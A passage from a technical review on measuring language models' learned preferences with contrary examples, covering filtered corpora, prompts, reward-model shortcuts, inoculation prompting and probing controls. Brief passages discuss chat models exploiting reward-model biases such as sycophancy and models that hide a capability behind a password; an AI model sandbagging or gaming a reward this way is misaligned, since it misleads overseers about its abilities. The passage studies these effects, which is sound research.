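| Phenomenon | 10M words: removed / put back | 50M words: removed / put back | 100M words, nothing removed | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
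| Questions | 55.7 / 55.0 | 53.8 / 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 / 53.4 | 65.1 / 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Islands | 68.2 / 67.9 | 72.2 / 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 / 64.9 | 84.9 / 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn these rules to some extent from as little as 10 million words without direct evidence, though less efficiently than children. The result on questions supports this only weakly, because the scores are just a few points above chance and putting the direct evidence back did not raise them. The models may have failed to use either direct or indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues inserted questions with direct evidence only at the natural rate. Raising their share to 1% or 5% would show whether the models can learn from them at all.

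The result on reflexives is stronger but uneven. With the evidence removed from 50 million words, models scored 79.9% on pairs like the one above but 50.3% on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself" / "The boy said the girl's dad likes herself". The average of 65.1% is misleading because the models performed at chance on the second kind.

The filter removed direct evidence only for questions and reflexives, so the islands and "wanna" rows do not compare models with and without direct evidence for those rules. Models trained on the filtered text still did better on "wanna" at every size. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing many questions made those with "wanna" relatively more common. But the filter removed only about 0.3% of sentences, which seems too few to explain gains of roughly 9 to 13 points. Results also varied a lot between runs.

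### Word order without examples of it

In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) removed evidence by rewriting sentences. English speakers say "these two dogs", not "two these dogs", and most languages keep words like "two" closer to the noun than words like "these". In experiments with invented languages, people who have learned only phrases with one modifier tend to follow this pattern when they first have to use two modifiers.

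Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld gave language models a similar problem. In a corpus of 100 million tokens from Wikipedia, they found the noun phrases that had more than one kind of modifier (demonstratives, numerals and adjectives). They replaced each phrase with versions that had only one, so "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They then trained five models at each of three sizes (52, 110 and 350 million parameters) and tested them on 150 minimal pairs with two modifiers.

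The smallest, middle and largest models preferred the human-like order in 76.0%, 73.3% and 70.0% of the pairs, respectively. These results are clearer evidence of learning without direct examples than the result on questions, because the scores are well above chance and the models had seen almost no phrases of the tested kind. The preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral (94% for the two smaller models) and weakest for a demonstrative with an adjective, the combination for which people usually show it most strongly.

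What the models learned from is less clear. Adjectives have the strongest statistical association with particular nouns, so a model might place the more strongly associated word next to the noun. But Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found that these associations predicted the models' choices only 52–54% of the time. Another possible source is "the", which their filter did not count as a modifier. The corpus could therefore still contain "the two dogs", and a model that had learned that "these" behaves like "the" could infer "these two dogs". But the same inference would also predict a strong preference for "these big dogs", which the models did not show.

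The paper does not report a model trained on the unaltered corpus, so the result shows that the preference can arise without direct examples, but not how much stronger those examples would make it.

### What fine-tuning cannot show

Fine-tuning can show how readily a pretrained model adopts a rule, but not which part of its pretraining text made that possible. RoBERTa-base needed only ten contrary examples to classify sentences by irregular verbs instead of capital letters, because it had already learned to recognize the verbs. In principle, a researcher could remove irregular verbs from the pretraining text, put them back at several frequencies, and measure how the number of contrary examples needed in fine-tuning changes.

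Changing the pretraining text also tests a different kind of learning. Fine-tuning examples are labelled for a single task and are almost all the model sees while it learns from them, whereas sentences inserted into a corpus are unlabelled and mixed with millions of others. A model can also learn from the absence of a form in the corpus, which is hard to reproduce with labelled examples. Learning from unlabelled text is closer to how a language model originally acquires its grammar, and the text is closer to what a child hears, although children also learn from people and surroundings that the models never encounter.

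### Small corpora and large models

Each condition needs its own models, so researchers usually keep the models and corpora small. Just one of Leong and Linzen's experiments, the one with the invented verb, used 17 frequencies, two kinds of context and five random starting points, which comes to about 170 models.

Results from training on 100 million words or fewer can be a poor guide to results at larger scales. In Yang and colleagues' study, accuracy on questions did not improve between 10 million and 100 million words, but GPT-2 scored 78.7% after training on what Leong and Linzen estimate at 8 billion words. GPT-2 still scored below chance on "wanna", probably because the word is rare in written text. GPT-5.4, a far larger and newer model, scored above 90% on every part of the test, but it answered questions about which sentence was grammatical, so its scores are not directly comparable.

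Neither result shows whether large models can learn these rules without direct evidence, because nobody filtered their training text. Removing evidence also becomes harder as a corpus grows. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 30 useful reflexive sentences remained among 1.5 million after filtering. Those 30 hardly matter because putting all the evidence back made little difference, but the same error rate in a corpus a thousand times larger would leave 30,000.

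It is also unclear how a dose measured in a small corpus would translate to a large one. A hundred sentences are about 0.015% of the 675,000 in Oba and colleagues' corpus, and would be a far smaller share of a modern one. Wei and colleagues' corpus was more than a hundred times the size of Oba and colleagues', yet BERT still learned whether a verb form was singular or plural from 10 to 100 examples. This suggests that the number of examples may matter more than their share of the corpus, but the two studies' models and tests differ too much for a firm comparison.

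In Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's experiment, the larger models had slightly weaker word-order preferences, but they were also slightly worse at predicting new text. A larger model normally predicts text better if it has enough data and suitable training settings, so we may learn little from this comparison about what a well-trained large model would do.

Influence functions estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's output, so they may let researchers avoid some of the retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to grammatical generalization. The estimates could help researchers choose which sentences to remove or insert, but only retraining would confirm the predicted effect.

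## Contrary data in prompts, reward models and instruction-tuned models

Putting the test examples in the prompt requires no training, unlike experiments that alter the pretraining text. A generative model can label a new example based on a few labelled ones in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If two features fit the labelled examples equally well, the model's labels for new examples show which feature it used.

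### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

In January 2023, Si, Friedman and colleagues ran this test on two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. One version, davinci, had only been pretrained, while the other, text-davinci-002, had also been trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning).

Each prompt contained 16 examples, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on the sentiment or the topic. The test cases were positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test cases per pair of features and averaged the results over three random draws of examples.

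They covered four tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, judging the toxicity of online comments, deciding whether one text entails another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They paired each task's usual feature with alternatives such as length, capital letters, shared words, or the religion a comment mentions. They then replaced half the examples in the prompt with contrary ones, whose labels followed the alternative feature and contradicted the usual one. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the usual feature.

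| Usual feature / alternative | davinci, ambiguous | davinci, half contrary | text-davinci-002, ambiguous | text-davinci-002, half contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment / final punctuation | 98.3 | 73.1 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Sentiment / length | 98.4 | 35.2 | 98.6 | 76.1 |
| Sentiment / film or restaurant site | 56.1 | 0.3 | 92.4 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity / religion mentioned | 51.4 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 21.8 |
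| Entailment / genre of the text | 11.5 | 6.5 | 65.9 | 24.3 |
| Entailment / shared words | 30.5 | 31.1 | 60.8 | 48.1 |
| Yes or no / question word | 39.8 | 31.1 | 79.7 | 68.9 |

When the examples in the prompt were ambiguous, davinci and text-davinci-002 both usually followed sentiment. On entailment and question answering, davinci tended to follow the shallow feature, while text-davinci-002 tended to follow the feature the task normally depends on. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, in which case the difference would come from training on those tasks.

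Scores near 50% are hard to interpret, as are linguistic bias scores near zero in MSGS. This experiment also had no control tasks, so it is unclear whether the models could detect all of the features.

In the most striking result, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment rather than punctuation in 98% of its answers, even though half of the examples were contrary. Punctuation gave the right label for all 16 examples and sentiment for only 8, no better than chance. The labels may have contributed, because 1 stood for "positive" in the ambiguous examples, a common convention that the model could have applied without relying much on the examples.

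Contrary examples favouring entailment did not help davinci much either, and it followed entailment in only 50% to 55% of its answers, whichever alternative entailment was paired with. It mostly stopped following genre and shared words but did not reliably use entailment instead, much like the small networks that stopped using the number 2 without learning the harder rule.

### Describing the feature

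Si and colleagues also tried telling the models which feature to use. They added an instruction, replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", or followed each example with a one-line explanation of its label. The next table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models followed the alternative feature.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
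|---|---|---|
| Half of the examples contrary | +18.6 | +21.1 |
| Meaningful labels | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |

For text-davinci-002, all three kinds of description worked better on average than eight contrary examples. Descriptions worked well for genre but poorly for shared words, where an instruction lowered the score by 3.8 points and contrary examples raised it by 12.7. Gains from descriptions are also weaker evidence that a model learns from examples, since it might follow a clear instruction without any examples.

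### How a prompt differs from a weight update

Fine-tuning on contrary examples changes the model's weights to reduce its error on them, and the change persists after training. Putting the examples in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so their effect lasts only as long as the prompt and depends entirely on what earlier training taught the model to do with examples. A prompt test therefore measures how readily a model infers a rule from text it is reading, whereas a fine-tuning test measures how readily further training changes the model's existing rule.

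The examples may also work mainly by showing the model which familiar task to perform. Si and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sewon Min and others in which models largely ignored how the examples' inputs and labels were related. That would help explain why eight contrary examples had so little effect on punctuation.

A prompt test leaves the model unchanged, so new learning in the weights cannot explain a success. A failure is less informative, because fine-tuning on the same examples might still have worked.

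### Shortcuts in reward models

Many chat models are trained partly with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, as in Cruz and colleagues' experiment with film reviews. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the chat model may learn to exploit it.

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It turns the difference between their scores into a probability:

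P(answer 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

A lead of 2 points, for example, gives a probability of 88%. If the better answers in the training pairs also tend to be formatted as lists, the model can fit the data partly by giving lists higher scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for five such preferences in four reward models with roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters. The features were length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both answers in a pair were rewritten, the reward model is less likely to be responding to some other effect of the rewriting. Three people also chose between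 the answers in each pair.

The study reports skew, the percentage of pairs in which the reward model prefers the answer with the added feature, and miscalibration, the percentage in which its choice differs from the human majority. A model and the human majority could have the same skew and still disagree on every pair, if the model preferred the longer answer in one half of the pairs and the majority preferred it in the other half.

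The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, about the same rate as people. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

The training data may explain some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models had therefore learned to favour features that people did not, but these results do not show that the imbalance in the training data was the cause. Testing that would require training a reward model on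 balanced data.

### What the added counterexamples changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the worse answer. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included 250 ordinary examples. As in inoculation by fine-tuning, the contrary examples came after the original training. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

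| Feature | Contrary pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

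Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. A reward model trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness lost about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure, so it could miss damage to particular kinds of judgement.

The models clearly improved only on jargon and vagueness. They preferred longer answers less often, but there is little evidence that they agreed with people more about length. Miscalibration seems to have risen slightly for structure and sycophancy, although both intervals include zero. The models had already matched people's preference for structure and had preferred sycophantic answers less than people did, so the added pairs pushed them away from human judgements.

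In every new pair, the answer with the added feature was the worse one. A model could therefore learn to give a lower score to any answer that contains jargon, just as BERT apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". Adding pairs in which the better answer contains jargon would make that shortcut less useful. The test and training answers also came from similar GPT-4o prompts, so the gains may be smaller on jargon that people write.

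The repair is weak evidence of what the models had already learned. Several hundred pairs might be enough to teach a simple preference against lists, and the study used only one amount of data per feature, so it doesn't show how the effect varies with the amount of data. The comparison before the repair is better evidence.

### Measuring a shortcut without further training

A similar comparison can measure how strongly a model relies on a shortcut without training it further. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to edit only the shortcut in each test text, such as the gender in a biography when the task is to identify the person's occupation. They then measure how far the edit moves the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

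shift = average of [log-odds with shortcut value *a* − log-odds with shortcut value *b*]

Suppose women are the subjects of 80% of the biographies for one occupation and 20% for another. If a model had learned these proportions exactly, editing a biography to change its subject from a man to a woman would raise the model's log-odds for the first occupation over the second by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), or about 2.8. The shift would be zero if the model did not use gender. The calculation assumes that gender and the other evidence in the text are independent within each occupation, and that the edit changes nothing else.

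Averaging the model's predictions over the edited versions can also reduce its reliance on the shortcut. In tests on six language models, the best version of this method often worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. Because the method doesn't change the model's weights, it can show how strong the shortcut is but not how much contrary training would be needed to remove it.

### Contrary answers in instruction tuning

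Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, varied the proportion of contrary data, but used a different kind. They fine-tuned 23 models with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters on 11,265 instructions and answers, altering 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers in one of four ways. The altered answers contradict a model's general tendency to answer normally, but don't distinguish a target feature from a spurious one.

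| Altered answers | How often models followed the pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in reverse order | nearly always, from a dose of 25% | near 0% from a dose of 25% |
| Words in reverse order | nearly always, from a dose of 25% | about 45% at a dose of 25%, then lower |
| Contradicts the details of the request | levels off at about 70% | about 25% at high doses |
| Belongs to another question | rises gradually, nearly always only at 100% | falls gradually from about 80% to 0% |

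For reversed text, Scaria and colleagues put each answer back into normal order before grading its accuracy. A high score therefore means the model gave the right answer backwards. A correct answer written in normal order would be reversed into unreadable text and probably count as wrong, so low accuracy does not necessarily mean the model had lost the knowledge.

The near-perfect adoption of reversed text is surprising when only 25% of the training answers were reversed. Nothing in the questions indicated which answers would be reversed, so a model that copied the training proportions would reverse about a quarter of its answers. It would be useful to inspect the raw answers, or repeat the test with a different scoring method, before concluding that 25% reversed data almost completely changes a model's behaviour.

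The gradual change with unrelated answers is easier to explain. Scaria and colleagues paired each question with a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset, so a model couldn't use the question to predict the answer. The remaining normal answers still trained the model to respond relevantly, until all the answers were random. Contradictory answers are more predictable because a model can work out what was requested and do the opposite.

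Larger models generally learned this contradictory pattern better, especially in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse". The larger drops in accuracy partly reflect higher starting accuracy, since Phi-4 Mini began at 96.6% and the smallest Gemma 3 at 42.1%. The larger models' stronger adoption of the pattern is better evidence that size has an effect.

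For reversed text, the effect of model size depended on the family. At a dose of 25%, accuracy on reversed words rose from 19.6% in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 51.2% in the 3-billion-parameter one, but Gemma 3 showed no steady trend. Scaria and colleagues describe the higher scores as greater resistance to contamination. Given how they graded accuracy, the scores may instead show that the larger Qwen models were better at learning to reverse their answers while keeping the content correct.

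The lowest dose was about 2,800 examples, whereas some earlier experiments used 10 or 100. The study therefore cannot show how little contrary data is enough to change a model. It also lacks a true zero dose, because the baselines are instruction-tuned models that were not trained further on the clean data. The difference between the baseline and 25% therefore combines the effect of the altered answers with that of fine-tuning itself.

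### The same examples with a different instruction

Inoculation prompting leaves unwanted behaviour in the training data and adds an instruction to behave that way. Unlike inoculation by fine-tuning, it adds no contrary examples. After training, researchers remove the instruction and check whether the behaviour remains.

Two papers from 2025 share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, then gave it ordinary prompts on other subjects.

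| Instruction during training | Answers without the instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Spanish, in capitals |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English, often in capitals |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish, almost never in capitals |

The maths problems and answers were the same in all three cases. As in other ambiguous data, the two traits always occurred together. Tan and colleagues separated them by changing the context in which the model saw the existing answers, though adding capitalized English answers could also have worked.

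They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to make it part of its general behaviour. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4.1 gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. By the formula in the discussion of description length, encoding the choice of Spanish takes 6.6 bits without the instruction and 0.01 bits with it. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so most of what remains to learn is the capitals.

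Several further experiments support this explanation. In one, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish half included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. Adding an instruction to speak French to the French half made it answer in Spanish.

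In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob" now worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, although the model had learned that association too. What a model learns from the same words can therefore depend on its earlier training.

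### Accounting for a spurious correlation

*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and colleagues applies the method to an ordinary shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this relation in the test, so a model relying on the shortcut would do badly.

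One version of the training prompt told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. Averaged over at least ten runs, the best such instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, helped much less, so the gain did not come only from changing the prompt between training and testing.

A model that learned to *lower* its rating whenever a review mentioned ambiance would also do well on this test. Testing on reviews in which ambiance and rating are unrelated would reveal that mistake.

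The more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tends to suppress that behaviour afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for the ambiance shortcut and ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 in three other experiments. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a sycophancy experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

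### Inoculation adapters

This dependence on instructions limits the method, because a prompt may fail to bring out a behaviour that the model refuses to produce or has not yet learned. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model:

1. Train an adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait.
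2. Freeze it, then train a second adapter on data that show both the wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

Like the instruction, the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it.

In one experiment, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. An instruction could not make the original model use the cipher, and inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning it. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher.

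Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine experiments on five model families, with up to 70 billion parameters. On average, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals are wide and the results vary considerably between experiments, so the average advantage over the older methods remains uncertain.

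Removing the instruction or adapter does not necessarily remove what the model learned. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, some prompts could still bring out the suppressed traits. Riché and colleagues cite later work showing that inoculation prompting makes a trait conditional on context instead of simply removing it. In their own tests, the trait could return in response to prompts that negated the training instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. The basic adapter produced fewer and weaker effects like these.

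A test with only one neutral prompt could miss these effects. It could also miss the effect of contrary examples that always appear with a particular instruction, because the model might follow the corrected rule only when given that instruction. Testing with the original instruction, with related ones and with none would show how far the change extends.

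## Separating what the model already knew from what the test taught it

Training on contrary examples changes the model the researcher wants to measure. If the model then answers correctly, the researcher can't tell from the test scores whether it already had the target feature and only began using it because of the added examples, or learned the feature from them.

Using only a few contrary examples makes it less likely that the test taught the model what it appears to know, but does not rule it out. Jha and colleagues' small LSTM had no pretraining, yet ten contrary examples were enough to make it rely on the number 1 instead of the number 2. It could learn to detect a 1 from the 200,000 ambiguous sequences in the same training set. A researcher using the mixed design therefore has to consider what the model could learn from the ambiguous data as well as from the contrary examples.

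A model's failure to adapt is also hard to interpret, because it may result from the amount of contrary data, the learning rate, the length of training or the choice of examples. Some comparisons help narrow down the possible explanations.

| Comparison | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same architecture with random starting weights | It switches rules after as few examples | The training data are enough to teach the feature |
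| The same model trained on each feature alone | It cannot learn one of them | A failure to switch reveals nothing about its preference |
| The same number of ordinary examples | The scores change as much | Any further training would have had this effect |
| The same examples with arbitrary labels | The model learns these labels as quickly | Fast learning is not specific to the target feature |

Some earlier studies included one or two of these controls. Warstadt and colleagues tested each feature alone, and Min and colleagues added randomly labelled pairs. The arbitrary labels need the most thought, because a model can learn some arbitrary labels but not others.

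### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a version of the arbitrary-label comparison for probing classifiers. One of their real tasks was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from ELMo's representation of the word. In their control task, which Voita and Titov later borrowed, each word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only memorize the tags.

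selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results in percent for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network can memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

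Hewitt and Liang also ran probes on a version of ELMo whose context-reading layers had random weights. A network probe scored 97.1% on this version and 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training those layers. Selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained version and 8.8 for the trained one, which suggests that probes on the untrained version relied more on memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang also cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained models clearly beat untrained ones only when the probe had less training data. Training on many contrary examples could also hide the effect of pretraining.

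*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so pure memorization is the best strategy.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a more awkward problem, found by probing GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The study used two ordinary probes and a prompting method that trains a prefix added to the input without changing GPT-2's weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

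| Probe | Real tags: pretrained / random weights | Arbitrary tags: pretrained / random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 / 38.8 | 48.8 / 35.8 |
| Two-layer network | 94.0 / 47.9 | 69.6 / 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 / 13.1 | 74.5 / 7.7 |

On the pretrained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, about 20 points. But with random weights, it barely beats the 12.6% accuracy of always giving the most common tag, so by that standard it learns the least on its own. The two checks give different results because pretraining also helps with arbitrary tags, probably by making words easier to tell apart.

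For the two-layer network, pretraining added 46 points on real tags and 24 on arbitrary ones. Subtracting one gain from the other is only a rough guide, since the two tasks have different ceilings, but a good part of the 46 points may have little to do with parts of speech. A researcher who compared only pretrained and untrained models would credit all 46 points to linguistic knowledge.

The arbitrary labels should also depend on whatever clue the researcher suspects could explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real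 labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat the shuffled control. In an experiment with contrary examples, the suspected clue might be a template or a fixed phrase.

### Comparing dose curves

In a hypothetical experiment, a model learns to classify 10,000 sentences in which title case and a main verb ending in "-ing" go together, except in the contrary examples. The test measures how often the model follows the verb rule on sentences that have only one of these features. In a second version of the task, the experimenter randomly splits the verbs into two groups, and the label depends on the verb's group instead of its ending. That version has to use the same verbs in the test as in training, since nobody could guess the group of a new verb.

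| Contrary examples | Pretrained, "-ing" rule | Untrained, "-ing" rule | Pretrained, arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 55% | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 92% | 95% |

With 5,000 contrary examples, all three models have nearly switched, so a researcher who tested only that number would learn almost nothing about pretraining. With 100, the pretrained model is 80 points ahead of the untrained one, so the examples alone are not enough to produce the result. The pretrained model also follows the "-ing" rule 65 points more often than the arbitrary rule, so it is not just quick to learn any rule about verbs. If the last column had shown 85% with 100 examples, a general advantage in learning about words would have explained most of the result.

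Even the 80-point gap may exaggerate what pretraining contributed if both networks use settings chosen for the pretrained one. A network with random weights usually needs a different learning rate and longer training. A fairer comparison would tune each network separately and confirm that the untrained one can learn the "-ing" rule from unambiguous sentences. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to run the untrained network on the arbitrary rule as well.

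*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) plots real curves of a similar kind, showing how much information a probe gains about grammatical relations as its training examples increase, for BERT, two related models, fixed word vectors and random vectors. But these curves measure how fast a probe learns one feature, not when a model stops using another.

### Treating prior knowledge as a head start

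On these curves, prior knowledge is a matter of degree. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) propose that probing should likewise measure how much a representation helps a learner with a particular task, rather than how much linguistic structure it contains. They call this help the representation's inductive bias for the task.

Their criterion is the Bayesian model evidence, the probability that a representation *R* and a type of probe *P* give to all the correct labels before any training:

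evidence(*R*, *P*) = ∫ p(labels | *f*) p(*f* | *R*, *P*) d*f*

Here *f* stands for a probe's outputs on the whole dataset, and the integral averages over every probe of that type. The score for the representation is the best evidence that any type of probe achieves with it:

inductive bias of *R* = max over *P* of evidence(*R*, *P*)

The average gives a low score to probes that could fit any labels. Ten yes-or-no labels can form 1,024 different sequences. If a flexible probe is equally likely to produce any of them, its evidence for the correct one is 1/1,024. If another representation lets a simpler probe produce only four sequences, all equally likely and one of them correct, the evidence is 1/4. These correspond to description lengths of 10 bits and 2 bits. Immer and colleagues note that description length is equivalent to the evidence for a probabilistic model.

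They applied the method to 28 tasks, choosing among linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers. Random representations never beat pretrained ones, although they had oddly beaten ELMo when compared by accuracy. BERT was not always the best. FastText, which builds a fixed vector for each word from its parts, had a better inductive bias for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish.

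Unlike Lovering and colleagues' method, this one does not require researchers to decide which features are spurious. That is a drawback when choosing between two rules, because both rules give the same labels on ambiguous data and therefore the same evidence. A researcher could label disambiguating sentences once by each rule and compare the two evidence values. But the difference would describe the frozen representation, and fine-tuning the whole network might still favour the other rule.

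### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one

The same question has become important for newer models, because an ability that a little fine-tuning can bring out is easy to miss in ordinary testing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model has to absorb from its fine-tuning data. They add up the cost in bits of each training label just before the model learns from it, then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

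excess description length = total cost of *n* training labels − *n* × average cost of a new label after training

Three invented cases with 1,000 yes-or-no labels show how it works.

| Case | Cost of the training labels | Cost of 1,000 new labels afterwards | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability revealed | 10 labels at 1 bit, 990 at 0.1 bits: 109 | 100 | 9 |
| Ability taught | 500 labels at 1 bit, 500 at 0.1 bits: 550 | 100 | 450 |
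| Random labels | 1,000 labels at 1 bit: 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The models in the top two rows end up equally good, but one absorbed fifty times as much information as the other. The bottom row shows why a small excess means little unless the model has also improved.

Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall steadily with more data when fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has, and to rise at first when it teaches a new one. They summarize supporting results from a companion study of models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, teaching a model a related skill beforehand cut the information it needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the right kind of test because it changes what the model knows and checks whether the measure changes too, but the summary gives few details.

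The framework also helps to explain why a tiny dose can be enough. If pretraining leaves a model undecided between two rules, one contrary example could in principle settle the matter. If it leaves 1,024 equally likely rules, finding the right one takes 10 bits, and so at least ten yes-or-no labels on average. (Donoway and colleagues write that a single such label can supply many bits about the rule. A very surprising label can, but the average over possible labels is never more than one bit.)

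The measure has limits that apply equally to doses. It depends on the learning rate and other settings. A model can save many bits just by learning the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A small excess also doesn't identify what the model learned, since a model that quickly found a shortcut in the contrary examples would have a small excess too.

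A method is easier to trust if it has worked on models whose hidden abilities are known. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) studied models that displayed a capability only when given a password, and found that a small amount of fine-tuning brought it out without one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which cites that work, uses fast learning as a sign that a behaviour was already present, but finds the sign reliable only when a suitable number of the model's parameters are trained. Nobody seems to have checked contrary-example doses this way, by building some models with the target feature and others without it and seeing whether the dose distinguishes them.

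Models show a similar pattern when learning facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on medical terms and their identifier codes. The model learned a pair faster and more accurately if it already had some association between the term and its code, and the pairs with the strongest associations converged after about four to eight epochs. This is consistent with a head start, although the terms it partly knew may also have been easier to learn for other reasons.

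### A hundred runs of the same model

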